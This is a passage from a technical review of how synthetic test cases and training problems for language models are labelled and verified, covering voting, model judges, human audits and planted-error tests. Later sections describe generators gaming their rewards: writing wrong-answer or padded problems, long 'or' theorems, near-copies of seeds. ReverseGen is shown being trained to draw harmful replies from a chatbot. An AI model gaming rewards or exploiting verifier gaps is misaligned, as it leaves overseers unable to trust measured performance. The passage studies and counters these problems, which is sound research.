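R-Quest also uses the most common answer to each question as its label. In the tenth round, this label was right for only 54.69% of the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol considered valid, compared with 2.06% for R-Zero. The Solver still kept improving, so training can evidently work even when many labels are wrong. But a test set with almost half of its reference answers wrong would be useless for measuring a model.

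### Votes compared with computed answers

Most estimates of label accuracy rely on a stronger model's answers. Zhu, Zou and colleagues (2026), who train models to understand videos in *Tempo-Zero*, could calculate the correct answers because a program generated the videos. The program simulates a scene, such as a shell game in which an object moves around under cups, then renders it as a video and records every event. This record determines the correct option for each multiple-choice question.

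During training, the model answered each question eight times. Zhu and colleagues worked out which label a majority vote would have given in 7,420 cases. The "right" figure and the last row below were calculated by subtraction from their results.

| Result of the vote | Share |
|---|---|
| The most common answer was right | 38.7% |
| Two or more answers tied for first place | 8.8% |
| A wrong answer won, though at least one of the eight was right | 26.3% |
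| All eight gave the same wrong answer | 14.8% |
| All eight were wrong but did not agree | 11.4% |

Overall, the vote was wrong 52.5% of the time. R-Zero's band would have removed the cases in which all eight gave the same wrong answer, because it treats unanimous questions as too easy. But even with all unanimous cases removed, at least 49% of the remaining labels would be wrong, ignoring ties.

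The larger model was unanimously wrong less often than the smaller one (8.3% against 21.3%), but its vote was still wrong on 48.2% of questions. Both models are small, and they were trained on questions chosen to be near the limit of their ability. On a separate set of test questions, the larger model's accuracy rose from 26% to 43% during training. When a model is right so rarely, the vote will often go to a wrong answer, so the result doesn't mean that votes are wrong half the time in general. Zhu and colleagues didn't train a version of Tempo-Zero on the voted labels, so the experiment doesn't measure how much those labels would have harmed the model.

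### Requiring a clear lead

One way to handle evenly split votes is to discard the questions that produce them. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does this in DiagEvo, a self-play method that records why the Solver fails and writes new questions aimed at those causes. The Solver answers each question 12 times. DiagEvo keeps the question if the most common answer has between 25% and 75% of the votes and at least 1.6 times as many as the runner-up. An eight-to-four vote therefore passes, but a seven-to-five vote is too close.

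The rule removes many ambiguous questions, but 12 votes are too few to identify them reliably. If a question has two readings and the Solver chooses each equally often, the vote falls within the band 96% of the time. With the required lead, 35% of such questions still pass, because an even preference often produces a vote of eight to four or nine to three by chance. A sound two-answer question that the Solver gets right two-thirds of the time passes 47% of the time, as does an ambiguous question if the Solver prefers one reading by two to one.

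Adding the lead requirement raised DiagEvo's average on five mathematical benchmarks by 1.4 points. Wei and colleagues also had three differently trained Solvers label the same 200 questions after the fifth round, and compared the labels with human-verified answers. The Solver trained with only the agreement band, without the record of failures, labelled 65% correctly, down from 83% on the first round's questions. Training with the record raised accuracy to 72%, and adding the lead requirement raised it to 75%.

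The last difference is six questions out of 200, which could easily be chance. The comparison also covers all 200 questions, including those the filter would have removed, so it measures whether the filter led to a better Solver, not whether the questions it keeps have better labels than those it drops. A wrong answer that appears in eight of 12 attempts has as clear a lead as a right one would, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that an error shared by most of the Solver's answers can pass the filter.

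### Where agreement is good enough

Agreement remains attractive because it requires only a few extra answers and no reference, and it works on almost any question with a short answer. SIPDO, the prompt-tuning method, uses a three-voter check on its generated cases. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues for polling independently trained models and choosing the most common answer, which it reports can work better than using models trained to grade reasoning. According to the paper, this works only if the models' errors are not strongly correlated.

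The early rounds of self-play are another favourable case because the questions are still fairly easy and most of the labels are right, so the Solver can learn from them. Problems arise when the loop continues without an independent check, so Lai and colleagues' alternative to R-Zero adds a separate verifier.

Developers can also use disagreement to decide which questions to pay a better verifier to check, much as Vendrow and colleagues' audit used models' errors. They then don't have to treat the most common answer as correct. But a question on which the models all give the same wrong answer won't reach the better verifier unless the developer also sends a random sample of the questions on which the models agree, and the sample happens to include it.

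Asking the opposite question as well can expose some of those mistakes with little extra work. Gorbett and colleagues present models with a claim and its complement, exactly one of which is true. For the refund shop, these might be "the request is within the limit" and "the request is too late". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models do this, they share an error that a program can detect without knowing the right answer. However, two models that miscount the days in the same way would accept "too late" and reject "within the limit", and the check would miss their error because these answers are consistent.

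## Model judges and human reviewers, and how to test a verifier

Developers ask a language model, a person or both to judge what no program can calculate about a test case, such as whether a vocabulary question suits ten-year-olds or whether a scenario gives an agent a fair chance to act safely. Counting models' votes on the answer doesn't help much here, because models can agree on an answer to a bad question. Model and human reviewers also make mistakes, so developers need to measure how often they do.

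### Designing a model judge

It usually makes sense to check test cases with fixed rules before asking a model to judge them. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) generate tests for agents that handle tasks such as email and calendars. Scripts check the structure of each generated scenario, and then Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks whether it makes sense. A script gives the same verdict every time and doesn't overlook a missing field, as a model might. For the refund shop, a rule could confirm that a case contains two dates and that the reference answer is yes or no, but a judge would be needed to notice that the customer is really asking about postage.

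A single overall verdict makes it easy to miss a fault, since a well-written question can distract from a wrong answer. The judge in *KLEAR* checks eleven criteria instead. It first solves the question without relying on the proposed answer, so that a plausible wrong answer doesn't influence it. It then marks each option as correct, incorrect or ambiguous and assesses the question's wording separately, which shows the developer what to repair. But like any verifier that solves the question again, it may reject valid questions that are too hard for it.

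The judge in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sees the answer key and several models' responses. In a test on 100 GSM8K questions, about 98% of the questions it called invalid were in fact invalid. But of the 30 or so invalid questions, about 28 had grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong answer. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the judge finds ambiguity and wrong answers, the faults that matter most in generated cases. The 98% figure also doesn't account for faults the judge missed.

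Tools let a judge look up facts it would otherwise have to recall. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, uses web search to check whether a question has already appeared online. A judge of factual questions needs the document the generator used, or it may reject a correct answer it can't confirm.

The judge should come from a different model family than the generator, because related models tend to share misunderstandings. Naik and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the scenarios, check them and grade the results, so a misunderstanding could go unnoticed in all three steps unless a human reviewer catches it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models checking their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so most of the risk was in accepting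 wrong answers.

Asking the same judge again doesn't solve this. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance of false acceptance as varying from case to case. If a judge accepts the same 10% of invalid cases every time, because it shares the generator's misunderstanding, no number of repeats brings the false acceptance rate below 10%.

A judge unrelated to the model it grades can still judge poorly. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, reports almost no sign that its judges favoured models from their own families. But excluding one model's responses, each judge on its panel accepted at least 90% of the incorrect steps it graded.

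### A generator, an adversary and a judge

*The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes CLAIM, a system that writes English questions for American schools, grades 1 to 12. Some questions have one correct option, some have several, and some ask the student to fill in a blank. The reference answer for a fill-in question must list every acceptable word.

A language model first drafts the question in the role of an "architect". For each wrong option, it must also give the misunderstanding that would lead a student to choose it. For a fill-in question, it writes a complete passage, removes one word and rewrites any phrase that reveals the word.

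The same model then receives a new instruction in the same conversation, to act as a hostile reviewer and find flaws. For fill-in questions, the instruction lists five attacks:

1. Try each listed answer in the blank, and delete any that changes the meaning.
2. Think of three to five other words an expert might write, and add any that fit.
3. Check whether the words just before the blank give the answer away, as in "badge of ___".
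4. Check whether the passage already answers the question.
5. Check the facts in the explanation.

The attacks are specific because models correct themselves poorly when told only to check their work. But the reviewer is the same model that wrote the draft, and its earlier reasoning may still be in its context. We can't tell from CLAIM's records how much the review helps, because only two models wrote fill-in questions both with the review and under an older one-step method. One model's pass rate was 6.2 points higher with the review, and the other's was 3.7 points lower.

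CLAIM's judge is a commercial evaluator built on a model that none of the generators use. It scores each question on more than 100 criteria, and the weakest area limits the total, so good style can't make up for a wrong answer. A question passes if it scores above 0.85. CLAIM gives the generator examples of accepted and rejected questions, along with rules drawn from the 44,844 pieces of feedback it had collected from the judge.

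In the final run, 97.8% of 9,074 questions passed. The questions may have been good, or the prompts may have adapted to this judge's preferences. To find out more, Chen and colleagues had three other models judge 100 questions of each type without seeing the original verdicts. These are the shares they accepted:

| Judge | One correct option | Several correct options | Fill-in |
|---|---|---|---|
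| CLAIM's own judge | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 96% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 95% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Of the questions that had passed, Gemini and GPT-5.1 both rejected 9.9% of the fill-in questions and 1.0% of the multiple-choice questions with one correct option. The most common reason was that the reference answer left out an acceptable word, so a student who wrote that word would be marked wrong.

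The judges often disagreed about which questions to reject. Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.13 between each new judge and the original, after adjusting for how rarely questions failed in the final run. The new judges agreed no better with one another than with the original. The share of valid questions could therefore be quite different from the 97.8% that one judge accepted. Chen and colleagues had not yet had experts review the questions or students answer them.

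They also sorted 3,556 rejected questions by reason for failure, using a keyword search of the judge's feedback. GPT-5.1 then labelled 450 of these from the same feedback, and κ between the two sets of labels was only 0.27. The keyword search found poor wrong options in 90.7% of the rejected questions with one correct option, compared with 22.0% according to GPT-5.1. The judge's feedback nearly always discusses the wrong options, even when the fault lies elsewhere, and a keyword search can't distinguish criticism of those options from a passing mention.

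The keyword method also attributed 17% to 22% of failures to phonetics, compared with 2% or less for GPT-5.1. Chen and colleagues withdrew their suggestion that phonetics needed special tools. But by both methods, about 36% of the rejected fill-in questions had the wrong difficulty, mostly because a student could copy the answer from the text or guess it from a familiar phrase.

The poor labels mattered because CLAIM used the same keyword categories to choose which past mistakes to show the generator. Having a sample relabelled first would help anyone who sorts failures automatically.

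In a small manual audit of one model's fill-in questions for grade 12, the number that accepted too many answers fell from eight to three as the instructions grew from about 15 rules to 42, while the number that accepted too few rose from two to four. Chen and colleagues read this as a trade-off between the two errors. But the total also fell, from ten to seven, and with so few cases it is hard to tell a trade-off from a modest improvement.

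### Scenarios with no single right answer

Tests of behaviour often have no reference answer. Suppose an agent helps manage building permits, and a user presses it to close a file although a fire-safety reinspection is still pending. The agent could acceptably consult a supervisor or write a note about the missing inspection, but it should not close the file. Such a scenario is valid if it is realistic, tests the intended behaviour, and offers both a clearly safe option and a clearly unsafe one. If it is unclear which options are safe, an apparent failure may be only a difference of opinion.

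The permit example comes from *ForesightSafety-SAGE* by Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026). Experts wrote seven scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk, and GPT-5.4 wrote 100 more for each. Fixed rules and scores from Claude Opus 4.7 reduced each hundred to 60. Two annotators then rated 160 of the retained scenarios from 1 to 5 on correctness of the risk label, realism and tool design. An annotator passed a scenario if all three of their ratings were at least 3 ("acceptable"). Of the 320 judgments, 307 (95.9%) were passes.

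The annotators gave the same verdict on 147 of the 160 scenarios (91.9%). The 13 disagreements account for all 13 failing judgments, so the annotators never failed the same scenario. Two people who each failed 4% of the scenarios at random would also agree about 92% of the time. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that the annotators could recognise a bad scenario.

The annotators saw only the scenarios the filter had kept, so their judgments also don't show how many good ones it discarded. Jia and colleagues chose the sample by the scenarios' order after filtering. If that order followed the quality scores, the sample would have been better than average.

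Another of their checks is more informative about whether the safety boundary was clear. Pairs of annotators read records of 160 complete runs and agreed on whether the agent had acted safely in 128 of them (80%). Some of the disagreement may be due to borderline behaviour in a clear scenario, but a realism rating wouldn't have revealed any of it.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) test 24 models on 904 scenarios, in many of which good behaviour has a downside. In one, a user claims experience at a startup accelerator to get the model to withdraw a sound criticism of a business. Each scenario lists desired and problematic behaviours. Human reviewers rated 100 of the scenarios from 1 to 5, with five reviewers per scenario. The averages were 4.35 for how clear the user's intent was, 4.23 for relevance, 4.17 for whether the scenario tested the intended behaviour, 3.91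 for naturalness and 3.86 for plausibility. Petrova and Burden attribute the lower plausibility to deliberate attacks that ordinary users seldom attempt.

The average rating can be high even when a minority of scenarios are invalid, and none of the five questions covered whether the listed behaviours were the right ones. Realism ratings also can't show how often a situation arises in use, or whether a model will recognise the scenario as a test.

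In a separate check on 50 conversations, people and the model judge gave similar scores (a correlation of 0.84) but agreed much less about which problematic behaviours had occurred (an overlap of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1). This disagreement is a problem for anyone using the judge to identify failure modes.

### Testing a verifier with planted errors

A developer can test a verifier on cases whose validity is already known. The developer collects valid cases and makes copies of them with deliberate errors. The share of corrupted copies that the verifier accepts estimates its false-acceptance rate, and the share of valid cases that it rejects estimates its false-rejection rate.

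Thimmaraju, Vidra and Setty (2026) did this for *EnterpriseSynth*, which generates examples for agents that operate a company's software. Each example pairs a user's request with the command that would carry it out. Running the commands on live systems could do damage, so the verifier is an ordinary program that compares each command with the software's written specification. It checks that the command exists, that no required field is missing and that each value has the right type.

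In early tests, the verifier caught only 57% to 80% of the planted errors, partly because the program that reads the specifications skipped any field defined in a shared section. Fixing this raised the number of required fields it found in GitHub's specification from 67 to 1,721. The final version caught 43 of 44 planted errors (98%) and accepted all 45 valid examples. Testing with valid examples alone would not have revealed the skipped fields, because a verifier that checks too few requirements still accepts valid examples.

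The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 88% to 99.9%, and the false-rejection rate could be as high as 8%. Thimmaraju and colleagues also repaired the program that plants the errors, which may account for some of the improvement. A fairer test would use errors other than those that exposed the bugs. The verifier also checks only the form of a command, so it would accept one that charges a customer a negative amount.

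Developers should report how often a verifier accepts invalid cases separately from how often it rejects valid ones, because overall accuracy can be misleading when most cases are valid. Chen and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate CLAIM's judge and tested it on a set of questions, 6.7% of which the judge had rejected. One version agreed with the judge 93.4% of the time but caught only 8.3% of the rejected questions. Accepting every question would have given 93.3% agreement. A later version caught 63.1%, but most of the questions it rejected were ones the judge had accepted.

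Error rates can also vary widely by type of error. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports how well graders caught faults planted in records of agents doing clinical tasks. A rule-based checker caught 71%, a majority of model judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The benchmark's original grader caught 91% but missed all 38 cases in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), judges likewise caught most of the false findings planted in reports but undercounted findings that had been left out. Omissions, like the missing answers in CLAIM, give a judge no text to flag.

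A verifier's accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the problems and on which model made the errors. In *Variation in Verification*, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Stronger models' wrong solutions tend to be consistent from start to finish, with fewer obvious slips. A verifier tested on a weak model's mistakes may therefore do much worse on a strong model's.

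An average can also hide the fact that a verifier fails completely on some tasks. *VerifierBench* (2026) evaluates programs that models write to check agents' work, with one program for each task. Between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every attempt at their task. A developer who saw only the average might loosen all the programs slightly instead of replacing the minority that rejected everything.

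### Why planted errors are easier to catch

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) compares planted and natural errors in a system that answers questions about databases and withholds answers it scores as unreliable. Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, with 60 examples of each. The system withheld 70% to 100% of the altered answers, depending on the kind of error, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced on its own.

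It also withheld 35.7% of correct answers, so it was only slightly more likely to withhold a wrong answer than a right one. Another model graded the answers, and a more lenient version of that grader changed the figures somewhat, but the gap between planted and natural errors is large.

One explanation is that the system had been designed to catch every kind of error that was planted. Natural errors include kinds that nobody thought of. A verifier can therefore do well on errors its own developers listed and still miss most of the errors a generator makes.

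Even planted errors that look realistic can be unrepresentative of real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of model-written faulty programs for students' work and rated them more plausible than the real ones. But the model mostly made clean, single mistakes, while students' errors were messier. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also raises the concern that models will plant the kinds of mistake that models notice. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), all the automatic reviewers of scientific papers did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions.

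A harder test is to search for errors that the verifier misses. *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to programs that score conversational replies. On one dataset, jumbled replies fooled the programs 31% of the time on average, while bad replies found by search fooled them 94% of the time. The search measures how badly a verifier can fail, which is useful if a generator will be trained against it, but it doesn't estimate how often the verifier fails on ordinary cases.

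The planted errors need checking as well. Moving a refund request from 10 March to 11 March leaves the right answer as "yes", so a verifier that accepts the altered case is correct. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) reports a set of test texts in which a length limit had cut off one model's output. The usual statistical checks didn't reveal the fault, and someone found it only by reading the texts.

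### Auditing accepted and rejected cases

A random sample of the generator's output contains the errors the generator actually makes, in their usual proportions. People can review such a sample to estimate the verifier's error rates, but the sample has to include cases the verifier rejected.

For *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the researchers reviewed 150 groups of generated questions that a model judge had approved and found no mistakes. With 95% confidence, the share of approved groups that contain mistakes is therefore below about 2%. This is good evidence about the quality of the questions, but if the generator had written few bad ones, a judge that approved everything would have passed the same audit.

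Suppose that a verifier accepts 9,000 of 10,000 generated cases, and reviewers examine 200 accepted and 200 rejected cases at random. They find that 4 of the accepted cases are invalid (2%) and 100 of the rejected cases are valid (50%). Scaled up to all 10,000 cases:

- The verifier accepted about 180 invalid cases and rejected 500, so its false-acceptance rate is 180/680, or 26%.
- It rejected about 500 of 9,320 valid cases, so its false-rejection rate is 5%.

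A developer who audited only the accepted cases would have found the 2% but not the 26%. The 26% is a rough estimate because it depends on finding four invalid cases in a sample of 200. Allowing for chance in that count alone, the false-acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 48%. Apparent failures also need their own sample.

Reviewing both good and bad cases shows how many good ones a judge would discard, as well as how many bad ones it would catch. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a clinician audited 60 generated medical items and rejected 10. Gemini 3.6 Flash would have caught nine of those 10 but discarded 17 of the 50 good items, while Gemma-4-31B would have caught eight and discarded 11. The difference of one bad item means little, but both judges would have discarded a substantial share of the good items.

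The value of an audit also depends on what the reviewers check. In *MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with misleading context, two annotators approved 149 of 150 sampled items. They were told to assume the source facts were correct, so the audit tested how the items were constructed and could have missed a wrong reference answer. Reviewers should also work without seeing the verifier's verdict, which might sway them.

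When a large share of the cases is bad, it may be better to review every case. Legal experts did so for *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a set of generated questions about changes in the law, and accepted only 312 of 697. Naik and colleagues had at least two people examine every scenario and kept only those that both approved, which lets through fewer invalid scenarios but discards more valid ones. They used the reasons for rejection to improve the generator's instructions over three rounds. They also dropped tasks with several equally good solutions, because these made grading inconsistent. The remaining tasks are easier to grade but less like real work, where several solutions are often equally good.

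## Training a generator to write hard examples that pass verification

Most of the generators described so far follow written instructions. Developers can also train a generator, adjusting its weights so that it writes more cases like those that earned a reward, as R-Zero does with its Challenger. If the reward is for making the target fail, the generator learns to write whatever produces apparent failures. It can find real weaknesses this way, but it can also learn to repeat cases with a defect that the verifier tends to miss.

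### ReverseGen

*Forewarned is Forearmed* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReverseGen, an early generator of this kind. The generator first learns to imitate a small set of seed questions. The target model then answers the generator's new questions, and a program sorts them by whether the target failed. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of these questions to make the generator more likely to write the kind that caused a failure. After three rounds, the share of its questions that drew a harmful reply from the chatbot Vicuna-7B had risen from 5% to 88%.

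Before the target sees the questions, a program removes near-duplicates and GPT-4o mini removes those it considers invalid. The generator isn't penalised for the removed questions, so it learns nothing from them. If an invalid question gets past the filter and the target fails it, that question becomes an example for the generator to imitate.

One published example shows the risk. The generator was looking for multiple-choice questions that the target answered inconsistently. The question defines *f*(*x*) = *x*³ + 3*x*² + 6*x* + 12 and *g*(*x*) = *x*³ + 3*x*² + 4*x* + 12, and asks for *f*(*g*(*x*)). The answer must contain *x*⁹, but all four original options are cubic. Li and colleagues had added a fifth option, "None", to deal with invalid questions, so the right answer is "None". The target's ten attempts were spread over all five options, so the question counted as a success for the generator.

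The benefit for mathematics was small. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 79.9% on GSM8K before training, 81.4% after training on questions from a generator that had only imitated the seeds, and 80.9% when the questions came from a generator trained on failures. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant, the corresponding scores were 58.8%, 59.0% and 59.3%.

### Making the reward depend on the verifier

Lai and colleagues put the verifier inside the reward. In their method, VHG, the generator receives a seed problem and writes a new problem with a reference answer. The verifier checks the pair, and the target, which they call the solver, attempts the problem several times. The generator's reward is

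*R* = 0 if the verifier rejects the pair, and *R* = 1 − (the solver's accuracy) if it accepts.

| Generated case | Solver's accuracy | Reward without the verifier | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Valid and hard | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Valid and easy | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Without the verifier, the best strategy is to write problems with wrong answers. With a perfect verifier, only valid problems earn anything.

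An imperfect verifier can be good enough, but we can't judge that from its average error rate. Suppose that it accepts every valid case, and accepts a certain kind of wrongly labelled case with probability *b*. The average reward for that kind of case is *b*, which is higher than the reward for the valid case in the table only if *b* is above 0.75. A verifier that accepts 10% of invalid cases overall could still accept one kind more than 75% of the time, and training would reward the generator for producing that kind. The threshold falls as the solver improves. Once the solver gets 90% of the generator's hardest valid problems right, the average reward for those problems is only 0.1, and problems with any defect that passes verification more than 10% of the time have a higher average reward.

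### An exact check for integrals

Lai and colleagues first tested VHG on indefinite integrals, where the task is to find a function with a given derivative. Integrating can take ingenuity, but differentiating is mechanical, so a generator can start from the answer and work backwards. In one example, the seed is −1/*x*. Multiplying it by sin(ln|*x*|) gives

*F*(*x*) = −sin(ln|*x*|) / *x*,

and the product rule gives

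*F*′(*x*) = sin(ln|*x*|) / *x*² − cos(ln|*x*|) / *x*² = (sin(ln|*x*|) − cos(ln|*x*|)) / *x*².

The solver sees only the last expression and has to recover *F*. The verifier uses SymPy, a symbolic algebra program, to differentiate the proposed answer and compare the result with the problem. If the generator had dropped the minus sign from *F*, the derivative would have had the opposite sign and the generator would have received no reward for the pair. Without the check, the grader would have marked every correct solution wrong, and the generator would have received the full reward.

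The generator learned to write valid problems first and hard ones later:

| Training step | Valid problems | Solver's accuracy on valid problems | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6% | 36.2% | 0.20 |
| 50 | 65.2% | 42.0% | 0.38 |
| 200 | 75.5% | 17.6% | 0.62 |

The average reward in the last column is the valid share times one minus the solver's accuracy. At the start, about seven in ten problems received no reward because they were invalid, so the generator could increase its average reward most by making more of its problems valid. By step 50 most were valid, and making them harder became the better way to increase the reward. The share of problems that were valid and hard (solved at most 30% of the time) rose from 27.5% at step 50 to 58.5% at step 200.

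### What the solver gained

Lai and colleagues then trained the solver on the accepted problems and repeated the whole process twice. These are its success rates on a single try:

| Training | Competition integrals | Qualifier integrals | Textbook and online integrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-4B-Base) | 28.8% | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 38.8% | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| R-Zero, best round | 30.7% | 62.8% | 52.9% |
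| VHG, first round | 45.4% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| VHG, third round | 51.0% | 74.6% | 67.8% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, which added 20.0 points overall, compared with 2.9 in the second and 0.8 in the third.

VHG clearly beat R-Zero, but the two differ in more than the verifier. R-Zero takes its labels from majority votes and starts without any problems. VHG starts with textbook problems and worked demonstrations from a DeepSeek model, and adds other data when training the solver.

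The ablations test one of these other explanations, the demonstration data. Lai and colleagues gave that data to the solver trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and VHG's first round still beat it by 5.9 points on integrals (95% interval 4.6 to 7.1) and 1.5 points on general mathematics (0.9 to 2.0). So the demonstrations alone don't explain the gain. The intervals don't include chance differences between training runs, and each round was trained only once. No ablation removes only the verifier, so we can't tell how much of the gain is due to it.

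### Replacing the exact check with a model judge

For general mathematics, Lai and colleagues replaced SymPy with fixed rules and a model judge. The rules reject malformed problems, near-copies of the seed and degenerate answers. DeepSeek V3.2 then checks whether the problem is well posed, whether the solution is correct and complete, and whether the problem is related to the seed without merely copying it.

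The solver's overall score rose from 56.8% to 69.0% after one round. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 67.6%, and R-Zero reached 66.2% in its best round. The 1.4-point lead over ordinary reinforcement learning was smaller than the 4.3-point lead in the first round on integrals. A noisier verifier may partly explain the smaller lead, but the two subjects also differ in other ways, including how much good training material already exists.

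GPT-5.4 checked the problems again before the solver trained on them. This is a sensible precaution because the generator was rewarded based on DeepSeek's verdicts, so it was not trained to exploit GPT-5.4's mistakes. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a model judge can still accept subtle errors and underspecified problems.

A problem can also be valid and hard even though the generator added no difficulty. One of the published hard examples starts from a seed about a triangle with angles *A*, *B* and *C*. The seed gives two equations and asks for tan((*A* − *B*)/2) · tan(*C*/2). Told to make the problem harder, the generator added the condition that *a*/13 = *b*/15, where *a* and *b* are two of the sides. The original equations already imply this condition, and stating it makes the problem easier, because the requested quantity equals (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), which is now −2/28, or −1/14.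 The base model failed every attempt at the new problem, but the difficulty came from the seed.

### Training a model to write tests for programs

A generator of programming tests must write tests that are both sound and able to catch a wrong program. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model to solve problems and write tests, and introduced these two requirements one after the other.

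In the first stage, a test earns a reward of 1 if the reference program produces the expected output and the test isn't copied from the problem's examples. In the second stage, a particular faulty program must also fail the test. The faulty programs are the model's recent attempts, so the tests keep targeting its current mistakes.

In one example, the input lists some of the scores during a football match, and the program must find the most times the score could have been level. The model wrote a test with the scores 0–0, 2–2 and 3–3. The right answer is 4, because the score could also have been 1–1. The faulty program counted 2–2 twice and printed 5, so the test earned the reward.

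When Xu and colleagues used the second reward from the start, the model received almost no reward for a long time because it rarely wrote a test that met both conditions. They therefore switched to the second stage only once about 75% of its tests were sound. Training with only the first stage also worked less well than using both. To compare them, they had the seven-billion-parameter model write 16 programs per problem, discarded those that failed the public tests, and chose the program that passed the most generated tests. Adding the generated tests raised the success rate by 0.9 points after first-stage training and by 3.1 points after both stages.

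Training a model to solve problems did little to improve the tests it wrote. When a smaller model trained only to write programs used its own tests to choose among them, its success rate rose from 11.2% to 11.9%. After joint training on programs and tests, the same method raised the rate from 12.3% to 20.5%.

However, the reward doesn't check whether the input obeys the problem's limits. A reference program can run normally on an invalid input, as one did on the impossible tree in Zhang and colleagues' tests. If the model predicts the reference program's output and the faulty program gives a different one or crashes, the invalid test earns the full reward. Xu and colleagues assume in their mathematical analysis that all inputs are valid.

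The model also writes only one test at a time. If it wrote several, rewarding the number of correct tests would encourage it to write many trivial ones, and rewarding the share that are correct would encourage it to write only safe ones.

### Checking the solutions with proofs

In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), a generator writes formal specifications, and a solver writes a program with a proof for each. Verus checks the proofs, and the solver trains only on solutions that pass.

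The generator's prompt contains earlier specifications, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's success rate, and an instruction to write a new one at a chosen level. Because its weights never change, the generator has less opportunity to learn the verifier's gaps, but the prompt controls difficulty only loosely. The solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at specifications meant to be easy and 36% of attempts at those meant to be hard.

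Wilf and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and measured the average score over three benchmarks:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.3% |
| No difficulty labels | 40.9% |
| The same prompt examples every time | 38.7% |
| No proof check on solutions | 27.9% |

The proof check mattered most. Removing it cut the single-try success rate on the starting problems from 65.6% to 31.8%. Training only on verified solutions to the starting problems gave 34.5%, so generated problems helped on this set only when their solutions were checked.

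This ablation measures the value of checking answers, not problems. Verus also checked whether each specification was well-formed, and only 47.7% of the distinct ones were. Removing that check wasted computing time but didn't affect the scores, because a specification that doesn't compile can't be solved. A well-formed specification can still be pointless, like the one Xie and colleagues found that required only that the answer contain two numbers.

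### What a generator can exploit under an exact check

An exact check doesn't stop a generator from writing tedious problems. In the refund shop example, a program that recounts the days would accept a request padded with twenty irrelevant dates. The target model might well fail on that request, but the shop would learn little about how the model handles real customers.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to write theorems for the proof checker Lean, rewarding it for theorems that the solver could prove, but only rarely. Late in training, the generator began to write long conclusions made of many statements joined by "or". More than 80% of its theorems had this form, compared with less than 10% of the original ones, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long. Proving any one of the joined statements proves the whole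 conclusion, so the solver may have spent its effort finding one it could prove.

Bailey and colleagues' remedy is a model judge called the Guide. It scores each generated theorem on how simply it is stated and how relevant it is to a target theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved, and they multiply the generator's reward by this score. The theorems kept their normal length and form when the Guide was used. Without it, the solver had more provable theorems to train on but proved fewer of the targets. They estimate that the solver would eventually prove 65.5% of the targets without the Guide and 67.1% with it. This 1.6-point gap is only slightly larger than the 1.1 points by which such estimates varied in their checks.

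They also tried not training the generator. This prevented the gaming, but the solver soon learned to solve everything the generator could write. It proved fewer targets than it did with either trained generator, even the one that gamed its reward.

VHG's integrals also grew longer. The average valid problem went from 24 symbols and operations in the first round to 44 in the third, while nesting depth rose only from 6.2 levels to 7.2. In one published hard example, two of the three long terms add up to *e*^(∛*x*) · ln *x*. A solver may fail such a problem because it makes algebra mistakes, even if it can use the right method.

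Exact checks also don't prevent repetition, because a copy of a valid problem is still valid. Of 249 valid integrals that VHG's generator wrote in its first round, only 102 were distinct. Some repetition was to be expected because the generator wrote ten problems from each seed. Lai and colleagues removed duplicates before training the solver, but the reward did not discourage the generator from writing them.

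Some rewards directly encourage copying. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a generator of Lean theorems if training on the new theorem's proof would change the solver in much the same way as training on the seed theorem's proof. The generator can achieve this most easily by repeating the seed with different names. By the 75th round, 96% of the theorems eligible for the reward were near-copies of their seeds. With an ordinary difficulty reward, the share had fallen below 1% by the 40th round. Multiplying the reward by one minus the overlap in wording suppressed the copying.

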